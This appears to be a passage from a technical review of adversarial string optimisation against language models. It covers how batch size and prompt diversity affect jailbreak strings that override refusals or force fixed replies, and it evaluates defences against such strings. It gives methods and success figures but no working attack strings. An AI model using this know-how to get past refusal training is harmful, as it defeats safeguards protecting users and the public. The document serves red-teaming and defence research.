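The largest effect of batch choice comes from the 2024 study by Huang and colleagues. Each string had to make a model give one exact reply, whatever harmless question came before it. Strings found on a single prompt worked on 0.6% of other prompts. The researchers then tried batches of 50, taken mostly from a public collection of everyday instructions, and tested each string on 1,000 other prompts. These results are for Llama 2 and one target reply, a threatening message.

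| How they chose the 50 prompts | Success on test prompts |
|---|---|
| Near-paraphrases of one request | 5% |
| Least varied selection from 1,000 candidates | 82.8% |
| Random selections, average of five | 84.3% |
| Most varied selection from 1,000 candidates | 92.6% |

GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, all of which ask for three pieces of health advice. The researchers measured the similarity of two prompts by the cosine between the model's internal representations of them. The average similarity was about 0.79 among the paraphrases and 0.31 in the most varied selection.

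The other three results are much closer together. The random selections ranged from 80.0% to 90.1%, and two of the five did worse than the least varied selection. The most varied selection beat all five, but it was a single run about two standard deviations above their average. Even the least varied selection came from 1,000 unrelated prompts, so it probably covered many topics. Diversity may therefore matter little beyond the level a random sample reaches.

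The experiments on batch choice used only one target reply, which is a serious limitation because results varied greatly between targets. Huang and colleagues compared their full method on ten targets with the momentum search introduced in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The full method averaged 90.9% and the momentum search 83.8%, yet the momentum search did better on seven of the ten targets. Its average was lower mainly because it reached only 4.3% on one target, without which it would lead by 92.7% to 90.7%. The target used in the batch experiments was one of the three on which the full method did better, so other targets might show a smaller benefit from diversity.

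### Choosing and ordering the prompts

There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 prompts from 1,000, so Huang and colleagues started with the two least similar prompts, then repeatedly added the candidate with the lowest average similarity to those already chosen.

This procedure favours unusual prompts. Suppose the candidates are two geography questions, two cooking questions and a line of code. The similarity is 0.9 between questions on the same topic, 0.4 between geography and cooking questions, and 0.1 between the code and any question. For a batch of two, the procedure picks the code and one question, which leaves out either geography or cooking.

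Another method is to choose the prompts that best cover the candidates. We score a set of prompts by adding up each candidate's similarity to the closest prompt in the set. One geography question and one cooking question score 3.9, while a geography question and the code prompt score 3.7. If the batch has room for three prompts, both methods choose one of each kind.

*Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) tested this coverage rule, called facility location, as a way to choose a small set of test prompts that reproduces a model's scores on a much larger set. Across 18 models and 61,000 prompts from 35 benchmarks, facility location had the lowest error for every set size from 70 to 200 prompts. A method that rewards diversity came closest, and methods that select by difficulty were among the weakest. This is only an analogy, because a good test set isn't necessarily a good batch for optimisation.

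The choice of prompts can also change during the search. *Model Performance-Guided Evaluation Data Selection for Effective Prompt Optimization* (2025) does this when improving ordinary, harmless instructions. Its method picks a varied set of examples, then replaces redundant ones according to how the model performs on them. This consistently beat other selection methods and added less than 1% to the computation, though the researchers tested it only with GPT-3.5.

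Huang and colleagues' search adds prompts gradually, starting with those closest in meaning to the target reply. The search got through the batch faster in this order than in any of ten random orders. The reverse order was faster still, but the resulting strings usually had a success rate about 10 percentage points lower on test prompts. Quick progress through the batch is therefore a poor guide to how well the string will generalise.

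### How large should the batch be?

Huang and colleagues also varied the batch size, using the same target reply. The next table shows their results alongside those of *Semantic Router*, which varied the number of images used to optimise a frame for two vision-language models. All figures are success rates on new prompts or images.

| Batch size | Fixed reply, Llama 2 | Frame, LLaVA | Frame, InternVL3 |
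|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.4% | 10% | 65% |
| 20 | 87.0% | 53% | 98% |
| 30 | 76.1% | 58% | 90% |
| 40 | 78.3% | 83% | 100% |
| 50 | 92.6% | 95% | 98% |

Ten examples were too few in every case. The LLaVA frame optimised on ten images worked on all ten but on only 10% of new ones, so it had fitted features peculiar to those images. A frame optimised on 50 images worked on 96% of them and 95% of new ones.

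Beyond 20 prompts, the text results rise and fall without a clear pattern. Each comes from one run, and random selections of the same size differed by up to 10 points, so chance could explain much of the variation. If Huang and colleagues selected prompts the same way for every size, the batches of 30 and 40 contained all the prompts in the batch of 20. The drop from 87.0% to 76.1% would then have to come from extra gradient conflict or an unlucky search.

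A much smaller batch can be enough when the test prompts are less varied. Liu, Yu and colleagues, also using Llama 2, optimised strings on five examples and forced a fixed reply in 81% of 1,400 test cases. But the test cases came from only seven tasks, such as spam detection and grammar correction, with one instruction per task, and some of those instructions were also in the batch. Success ranged from 96% on detecting hateful text to 36% on summarising, whose instruction was not in the batch.

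### What each extra prompt costs

Huang and colleagues timed each stage of one round of their search.

| Stage | 1 prompt | 50 prompts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the gradient | 0.37 s | 6.06 s | 16 times |
| Drawing candidate swaps | 0.55 s | 0.60 s | 1.1 times |
| Measuring the candidates' true losses | 2.90 s | 146.18 s | 50 times |
| Checking whether the string works | 0.78 s | 38.53 s | 50 times |
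| Whole round | 4.59 s | 191.37 s | 42 times |

The gradient takes relatively little compute because it needs only one backward pass per prompt. The true losses take much more because the search must run the model on every combination of candidate swap and prompt. With 100 candidates, one prompt needs 100 runs and 50 prompts need 5,000. A larger batch gives a better average gradient, but most of the extra compute goes into checking the swaps selected with that gradient.

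Starting with few prompts and adding more during the search saves some of this computation. A search that uses 50 prompts in each of 100 rounds handles 5,000 prompts, counting repeats. If it starts with one prompt and adds another every two rounds, it handles 2,550. By this measure, the search by Huang and colleagues handled an average of 6,383 prompts per target reply, compared with 47,705 for the momentum search, which used the full batch every time. The total for the search by Huang and colleagues ranged widely, from 1,991 to 23,478, depending on the target.

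### Answering in German

A harmless goal allows a cleaner test of generalisation. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis, Batuhan Akar looked for strings that make a model answer English prompts in German. Akar first subtracted the model's average activations on English examples from those on German examples. The result is a steering vector, a direction that, when added to the model's activations, makes it more likely to answer in German. Akar then searched for a string that would produce the same activations as adding this vector, measured at the marker tokens just before the reply. The search used no target text.

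This objective avoids one source of conflict described earlier, because no target restates its prompt's request. Each prompt still has its own target activations, but they all come from adding the same vector. For each of three models, Akar optimised one string on 20 prompts and tested it on 30 new prompts.

| Model | German replies, 20 prompts in the batch | German replies, 30 new prompts |
|---|---|---|
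| Gemma 2 2B | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.0% | 96.7% |

Twenty prompts were therefore enough for a string that usually worked on new ones. The drop on Gemma and Qwen suggests the string also fitted features of its batch, but the samples are small. On Gemma it worked on 18 of 20 prompts in the batch and 22 of 30 new ones, a gap that chance could produce. The steering vector also limits what the string can achieve. When Akar added it directly to Gemma's activations, the model answered in German 90% of the time.

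With a separate string for each prompt, the success rates were 86.7% on Gemma, 96.7% on Qwen and 100% on Llama. Sharing a string seems to have reduced the success rate on Gemma and Qwen, but only very slightly on Llama.

Akar improved generalisation without adding prompts. Halfway through the search, GPT-5.5 rewrote the string as fluent text, and the search continued from there. The success rate on new prompts rose from 73.3% to 96.7% on Gemma and from 96.7% to 100% on Llama. A readable instruction may depend less on quirks of the batch than a string of unrelated tokens does. The same step did not help when the goal was to overcome refusal.

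### One prompt per category, or several from a few?

Akar also applied the method to refusal, using a vector that points away from refusing, and compared two batches. The broad batch had 22 harmful requests, one from each category in the dataset. The narrow batch had 20, five from each of four categories. The table shows how often a classifier judged that the model had carried out a new request.

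| Model | Broad batch, new requests from the same categories | Narrow batch, new requests from the same categories | Narrow batch, requests from four other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.8% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.1% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.4% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| All three, successes | 28 of 66 | 27 of 60 | 23 of 60 |

The narrow batch did only slightly worse on unseen categories than on its own, with four fewer successes across three models. The broad batch did better on Qwen and the narrow batch did better on Llama. The totals are in the order predicted from the worked example at the start of this section, but the differences are too small to support that prediction.

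The experiment also leaves out the most useful comparison, because the broad batch used every category and left no unseen ones to test it on. The two designs were also tested on different requests, which may have differed in difficulty.

The results also depend on how Akar measured success. Under a looser measure, which counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, the narrow batch's success rate on Gemma fell from 85% on its own categories to 60% on the others. When the classifier judged the replies, the rate was 30% on both.

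### Topic, wording or resistance?

The 50 paraphrases varied in wording but shared a topic, a type of task and a form of answer, a list of three. Their 5% success rate shows that varied wording alone is not enough when the goal is a fixed reply. The prompts in the most varied selection differed in wording, topic, task and form of answer all at once. They included a request for the second derivative of an equation, a request to rate a café's service and a question about the longest river in India. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether topic, type of task or length mattered most.

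*Semantic Router* offers some evidence that varying the wording of the questions in the batch is enough to make an attack work on new questions for some models but not others. The researchers optimised two kinds of perturbation, a frame around the image and patches in its corners, on 50 different questions about the images, then tested them on ten new questions. The success rate, averaged over the frame and the patches, was 84% on both Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 but only 14% on LLaVA.

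For harmful requests, Ball and colleagues found that similarity of meaning explained at most 4.8% of the variation in whether a string carried over to another request. Their requests were all clearly different, so this need not conflict with the result for paraphrases. Huang and colleagues also compared clearly different prompts, and found that the least varied selection did about as well as random ones. The goals differ too, because weakening a shared refusal signal isn't enough to force a fixed reply.

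If resistance matters most, as the results on refusal suggest, we can estimate how many prompts a batch needs. Suppose a string works on every prompt whose resistance is below the string's push, and the search continues until the string works on the whole batch. Its push must then exceed the resistance of the most resistant prompt in the batch. If the batch and the test prompts are random samples from one population, the chance that a new prompt is more resistant than all n in the batch is 1/(n + 1). The string should therefore work on at least n/(n + 1) of new prompts on average, which is 91% for a batch of 10 and 98% for a batch of 50.

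Under this model, the batch's range of resistance matters, not its topics. A batch of easy prompts would produce a weak string, however varied their topics. Adding a nearly impossible prompt wouldn't help, because the search might never succeed on it.

The fixed-reply results don't fit the model. Ten prompts gave 46.4%, about half of what it predicts if the string worked on its whole batch, so strings for that goal must have relied on features of their own prompts. The German results fit on one of three language models. With 20 prompts the prediction is 95%, close to Llama's 96.7% but well above Gemma's 73.3%. The model doesn't apply to Akar's refusal strings because they worked on only 35% to 65% of their own batches.

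To separate the three kinds of diversity, researchers would need to optimise strings on batches that each vary in only one of them, then test all the strings on the same new prompts. One batch could reword a single question. Another could keep one sentence pattern and change the topic, as in "Name the capital of Peru" and "Name the inventor of the telephone". A third could keep the topic and pattern fixed and vary how unlikely the target text is before the search begins. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

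## What does the difficulty mean for testing and defending a model?

Suppose a safety team searches for one string that makes its model comply with a batch of harmful requests, and finds none. The model may be robust, but the search may also have been too weak, or the requests may conflict so much that no single string works on all of them, even though a few strings together would. In the last two cases, the model could still be vulnerable.

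### Reading a failed search

As a first check, testers can run the same search with a separate string for each prompt and test any shared string on held-out prompts. The results narrow down the cause.

| Separate strings | Shared string on its batch | Shared string on held-out prompts | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Fails | Fails | Conflict, or a search too weak for the shared problem |
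| Work | Works | Fails | Batch too small or too uniform |
| Fail | Works | Works | Separate searches too weak |
| Fail | Fails | Fails | Weak search or robust model |

The 2023 results on Llama 2 partly fit the third pattern, since the shared string did better than strings optimised separately for each prompt. So failing to find a string for a single prompt doesn't rule out a shared string that works on it.

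For the first pattern, a tester could split the batch in half in two ways, at random and by topic. If the shared search works on the topic halves but not on the random halves, conflict between topics is a more likely cause than batch size, since all the halves are the same size.

A low success rate can mean that the search is weak rather than that the model is robust. Zou and colleagues gave two earlier gradient-based methods, GBDA and PEZ, the same 25 requests as their own method. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the strings from GBDA and PEZ worked on 0% and 1% of held-out requests. On Vicuna-7B, they worked on 6% and 3%, while the newer method reached 98%. A team with only the older methods would have wrongly concluded that both models were robust. Testing those methods first on a model already known to be vulnerable would have exposed the problem.

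A weak attack can also make a defence look better than it is. Shafahi and colleagues tested an image classifier trained on perturbations made in a single gradient step. It labelled 95.2% of images correctly under the same one-step attack, compared with 91.4% of unaltered images, but a 20-step attack cut its accuracy to 0%. Higher accuracy under attack is a sign that something is wrong with the test. After one-step training, the gradient near an unaltered image can be very small, so it gives a one-step attack little information about how to change the image.

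The result of a search also depends on its random start. If a search finds a working string in 30% of its runs, five runs will all fail 17% of the time. Even ten straight failures rule out only per-run success rates above about 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

Testers can also use an embedding attack, which isn't restricted to real tokens. It directly changes the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, in arbitrarily small steps. If this attack fails too, the case for robustness is stronger, but even if it succeeds, there may be no string that works. On two 14-billion-parameter models with the *AnchorRep* defence, embedding attacks succeeded on 40% to 88% of requests, while optimised strings succeeded on 0% to 2%.

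Some defences interfere with the search. *Snare* (2026) describes one called TrapSuffix, which trains a model with 100 trap strings. It aims to make searches fail and to leave an identifiable fingerprint on the strings that successful searches produce. Against such a model, a search could have failed only because it fell into a trap.

Old adversarial strings are a poor test of a new defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) argues that testing against a fixed list of attacks shows only whether a defence holds against that list. The study used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model, and each attacker generated eight strings for every held-out example.

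### How much can several strings cover?

Gradient conflict limits how many prompts one string can work on, but anyone with several strings can try them in turn. Suppose three strings work on 50%, 40% and 30% of prompts. If their successes are independent, all three fail on 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21% of prompts, so at least one works on 79%. If the prompts they work on overlap fully, the three together still cover only 50%. If those prompts overlap as little as possible, the three together cover every prompt.

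Under the threshold model described earlier, the strongest string works on every prompt that a weaker one works on. If other strings work on prompts where the strongest fails, this suggests that the prompts differ in kind as well as in difficulty.

Zou and colleagues measured the coverage of four adversarial strings on 388 requests to commercial models from 2023. Three were short strings optimised on other models, and the fourth was those three joined.

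| Model | Best short string | Joined string | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 34.5% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |

On GPT-3.5, a tester who reported only the best short string would have found about half the measured exposure. Much of the difference came from joining the short strings into one, which is still a single fixed text. On GPT-4, joining the strings lowered the success rate because the model more often failed to understand the input and asked for clarification. Trying several strings helped most clearly on PaLM 2, where no single string worked on more than 36.1% of requests but at least one worked on 66.0%.

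These figures describe models that are long out of date, but the difference between one string and several still matters. A test report should state the number of strings tried along with the coverage, because adding strings can raise coverage but never lower it.

Mistakes in judging add up in the same way. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of refusals as successes, and the mistakes are independent, ten useless strings together will appear to cover 18% of prompts. *AnchorRep* checked successes against defended models by hand and overturned some automatic verdicts. Some replies, such as instructions involving an invented device, sounded cooperative but contained nothing usable.

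### Training against one shared perturbation

A direct defence against universal perturbations is to train the model on them. Shafahi and colleagues call this universal adversarial training. The weights θ and one shared pattern δ, with a size limit ε, pull the average loss in opposite directions:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,\,x_i+\delta)$$

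Here the loss measures how far the classifier's output is from the correct label. Ordinary adversarial training computes a new perturbation for every image at every step, usually with several gradient calculations. The universal version keeps one pattern throughout. In each round, training adds the pattern to a batch of images, updates the weights to lower the loss, and then updates the pattern once to raise it.

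This takes about twice as much computation as normal training. A variant that gets both updates from the same backward pass takes almost no more than normal training.

The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. For the test, the researchers computed a new shared pattern against each trained network instead of reusing the one from training.

| Training | Unaltered images | One shared pattern | Separate perturbation for each image |
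|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Universal adversarial | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |
| Per-image adversarial | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |

Universal training almost eliminated the damage from a shared pattern and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by under two points. Per-image training took about four times as much computation and lowered that accuracy by eight points, but it was much more robust when each image had its own perturbation.

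The split into shared and private parts would predict this. The pattern's update follows the average gradient over a batch, in which the private parts mostly cancel, so training does little to make the network less sensitive to them. Some protection against per-image attacks carried over, but how much depended on the update rule. When Shafahi and colleagues updated the pattern with the Adam optimiser instead of signed steps, accuracy under a shared pattern was nearly the same, at 91.6%, but accuracy under per-image attacks fell to 2.6%.

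The method also worked on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, but with a greater loss of accuracy on unaltered images. A shared pattern cut the accuracy of a normally trained AlexNet from 56.4% to 3.9%. After universal training, accuracy was 49.5% on unaltered images and 42.0% under attack. The variant that needs less computation reached only 28.3% under attack.

### Training against several kinds of attack

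A model trained against one kind of attack may be open to another. Wang and colleagues addressed this problem by applying their worst-case weighting to kinds of attack instead of images. They tested two kinds of perturbation on handwritten digits, one with a limit on the change to each pixel and the other with a limit on the total change. The table shows accuracy on digits altered by the stronger of the two.

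| Training | Small network | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel limit only | 66.3% | 78.8% |
| Total limit only | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| Both, equal weights | 72.2% | 84.3% |
| Both, worst-case weights | 73.4% | 84.8% |
| Both, equal weights, more varied attacks | 74.1% | 85.4% |
| Both, worst-case weights, more varied attacks | 74.3% | 85.5% |

Worst-case weighting beat equal weights by only 1.2 and 0.5 points. The last two rows add a term that pushes the two attacks in different directions, because Wang and colleagues had found that the attacks' gradients were strongly correlated. With that term, the choice of weights made almost no difference. There is also no general proof that this training converges. The earlier guarantee relied on the inner problem having a dome shape, which it lacks here because it involves both the weights and the perturbations.

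The kinds of attack differ much more on language models. *MixAT* (2025) reports the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack succeeds, which is the same measure of coverage applied to attack methods instead of strings. These results are for the chat model Zephyr-7B. The second-last column covers seven tests, including plain requests with no attack, and the last column is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answered.

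| Training | Optimised strings | Automatic rewordings | Handwritten attacks | At least one success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| On optimised strings | 0% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| On rewordings | 55.0% | 2.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| *MixAT* | 12.5% | 0% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| *MixAT* with optimised strings | 2.5% | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

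One model was trained on optimised strings and the other on rewordings. Each was vulnerable to the kind of attack it had not been trained on, and they ended up equally exposed. The model trained on strings would have had a perfect score on a test that used only optimised strings.

*MixAT* rewords each request and then makes small changes to the embeddings of the reworded request. It covers more kinds of attack than either technique alone, and it reduced the success rate of optimised strings to 12.5% without training on any. Adding optimised strings to the training helped further, but it took about eight times as much computation and made the model refuse more harmless requests. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test set of 40 harmful requests, so small differences mean little.

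### Suppressing the string's share of attention

Ben-Tov and colleagues designed a defence that needs no training, based on their finding that universal strings dominate the attention output at the marker tokens just before the reply. While the model runs, the defence ranks all the attention from the user's text to those markers and scales the strongest 1% down to a tenth. It can run on every prompt because it doesn't need to identify which tokens belong to an adversarial string.

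The defence was tested on 1,500 combinations of harmful request and adversarial string, chosen so that about 60% succeeded on each undefended model. It reduced the success rate to 9.3% on Gemma 2, 16.3% on Qwen 2.5 and 23.7% on Llama 3.1. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most one percentage point, and scores on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, fell by at most 2.2 points.

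The main limitation is that the researchers made the strings against the undefended models. The results show that the defence blocks these strings, but a search run against the suppressed model might find others that work through a different mechanism.

A defence can also pass a multiple-choice test of usefulness and still ruin the model for ordinary use. *AnchorRep* reports that Circuit Breakers, an earlier defence that disrupts harmful activations, turned 77% of Llama 3's replies to a set of harmless prompts into gibberish. The model's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell by only 1.6 points.

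### Do prompt-specific strings survive?

If refusal depends on a shared mechanism, a defender can try to protect that mechanism. The image results suggest that separate perturbations might still work against such a defence. On language models, whether they do depends on the defence.

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) removed the refusal direction from a model's activations during part of its training, so that the model had to learn to refuse without it. They first showed why this might work by restoring the direction to its usual strength in prompts where an attack had succeeded, which almost stopped four quite different kinds of attack from working. The table gives success rates before and after the training.

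| Model | Optimised strings, before | Optimised strings, after | No string, after | Direction removed, before | Direction removed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.1% | 13.3% | 7.6% | 53.3% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.5% | 16.6% | 5.8% | 85.6% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 61.4% | 11.6% | 5.2% | 92.8% | 18.8% |

Optimised strings still worked on 12% to 17% of requests. The trained models complied with 5% to 8% of requests without any string, so some of those attacks would have succeeded anyway. Training on perturbed embeddings, which doesn't target the refusal direction, left strings with similar success rates (11.8%, 19.9% and 14.9%) but needed roughly ten times as much computation.

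Several of the strings that succeeded on Llama 3 switched the model into Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied ones. The defender's sample is too narrow here, much like an attacker's batch that covers too few topics.

A second experiment shows that protecting the shared direction alone can be far from enough. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined two kinds of training on Llama 3 8B. One randomly removes the refusal direction at different layers and tokens. The other starts the model's reply with harmful text and trains the model to return to refusing. The table shows success rates for three attacks, the third of which supplies a harmful opening to the reply.

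| Training | Optimised strings | Refusal direction removed | Harmful opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 62.0% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| With harmful openings | 50.0% | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| With the direction removed | 50.0% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| With both | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Removing the refusal direction during training made the model immune to that attack, but optimised strings still worked on half the requests. Training on harmful openings alone did no better against strings, while combining the two methods reduced their success rate to 2%. One explanation is that a string can both weaken the refusal signal and make a compliant opening likely, so a defence has to block both routes. This fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that strings still help after the reply has begun.

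The undefended model resisted adversarial strings better than any of the partly defended ones, so extra refusal training can make a model more vulnerable to them. The combined method also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 6.89 to 5.94. On the other three models, adversarial strings succeeded 0% to 8% of the time with the combined method.

*AnchorRep* reports the strongest results against both types of string. It trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful requests differ from those of a second, fixed model. On Mistral, the rate at which strings optimised on one request worked on others fell from 51.3% to 1.8%. Strings optimised directly against five defended models worked on 0% to 2% of requests. Attacks that reword the request were harder to stop. One that uses a language model to refine its wording succeeded on 42% of requests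 to Llama 3, down from 50% before the defence.

*AnchorRep* attributes these gains to disrupting a structure that successful strings share, but its own tests cast some doubt on this explanation. When the researchers removed the term that pushes the representations apart, strings still failed on Mistral, probably because another term strengthens the refusal direction. In that test, the term mainly limited refusals of harmless requests. Without it, the model's refusal rate on those requests was 32 percentage points higher than the undefended model's, compared with 4 points higher for the full method.

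A different approach is to make refusal depend less on one direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model on more varied refusal openings can raise the stable rank of its refusal activations and weaken attacks that remove a single direction. Stable rank, roughly the number of directions that matter, is the sum of the squared strengths along all directions divided by the largest squared strength. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 give 11/9, or about 1.2, while three equal strengths give 3.

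Spreading refusal out should increase conflict between prompts, as with the separate refusal directions described earlier. That could make a universal string harder to find but barely affect strings made for single requests. The paper's attacks don't test this prediction because they remove a direction from the activations.
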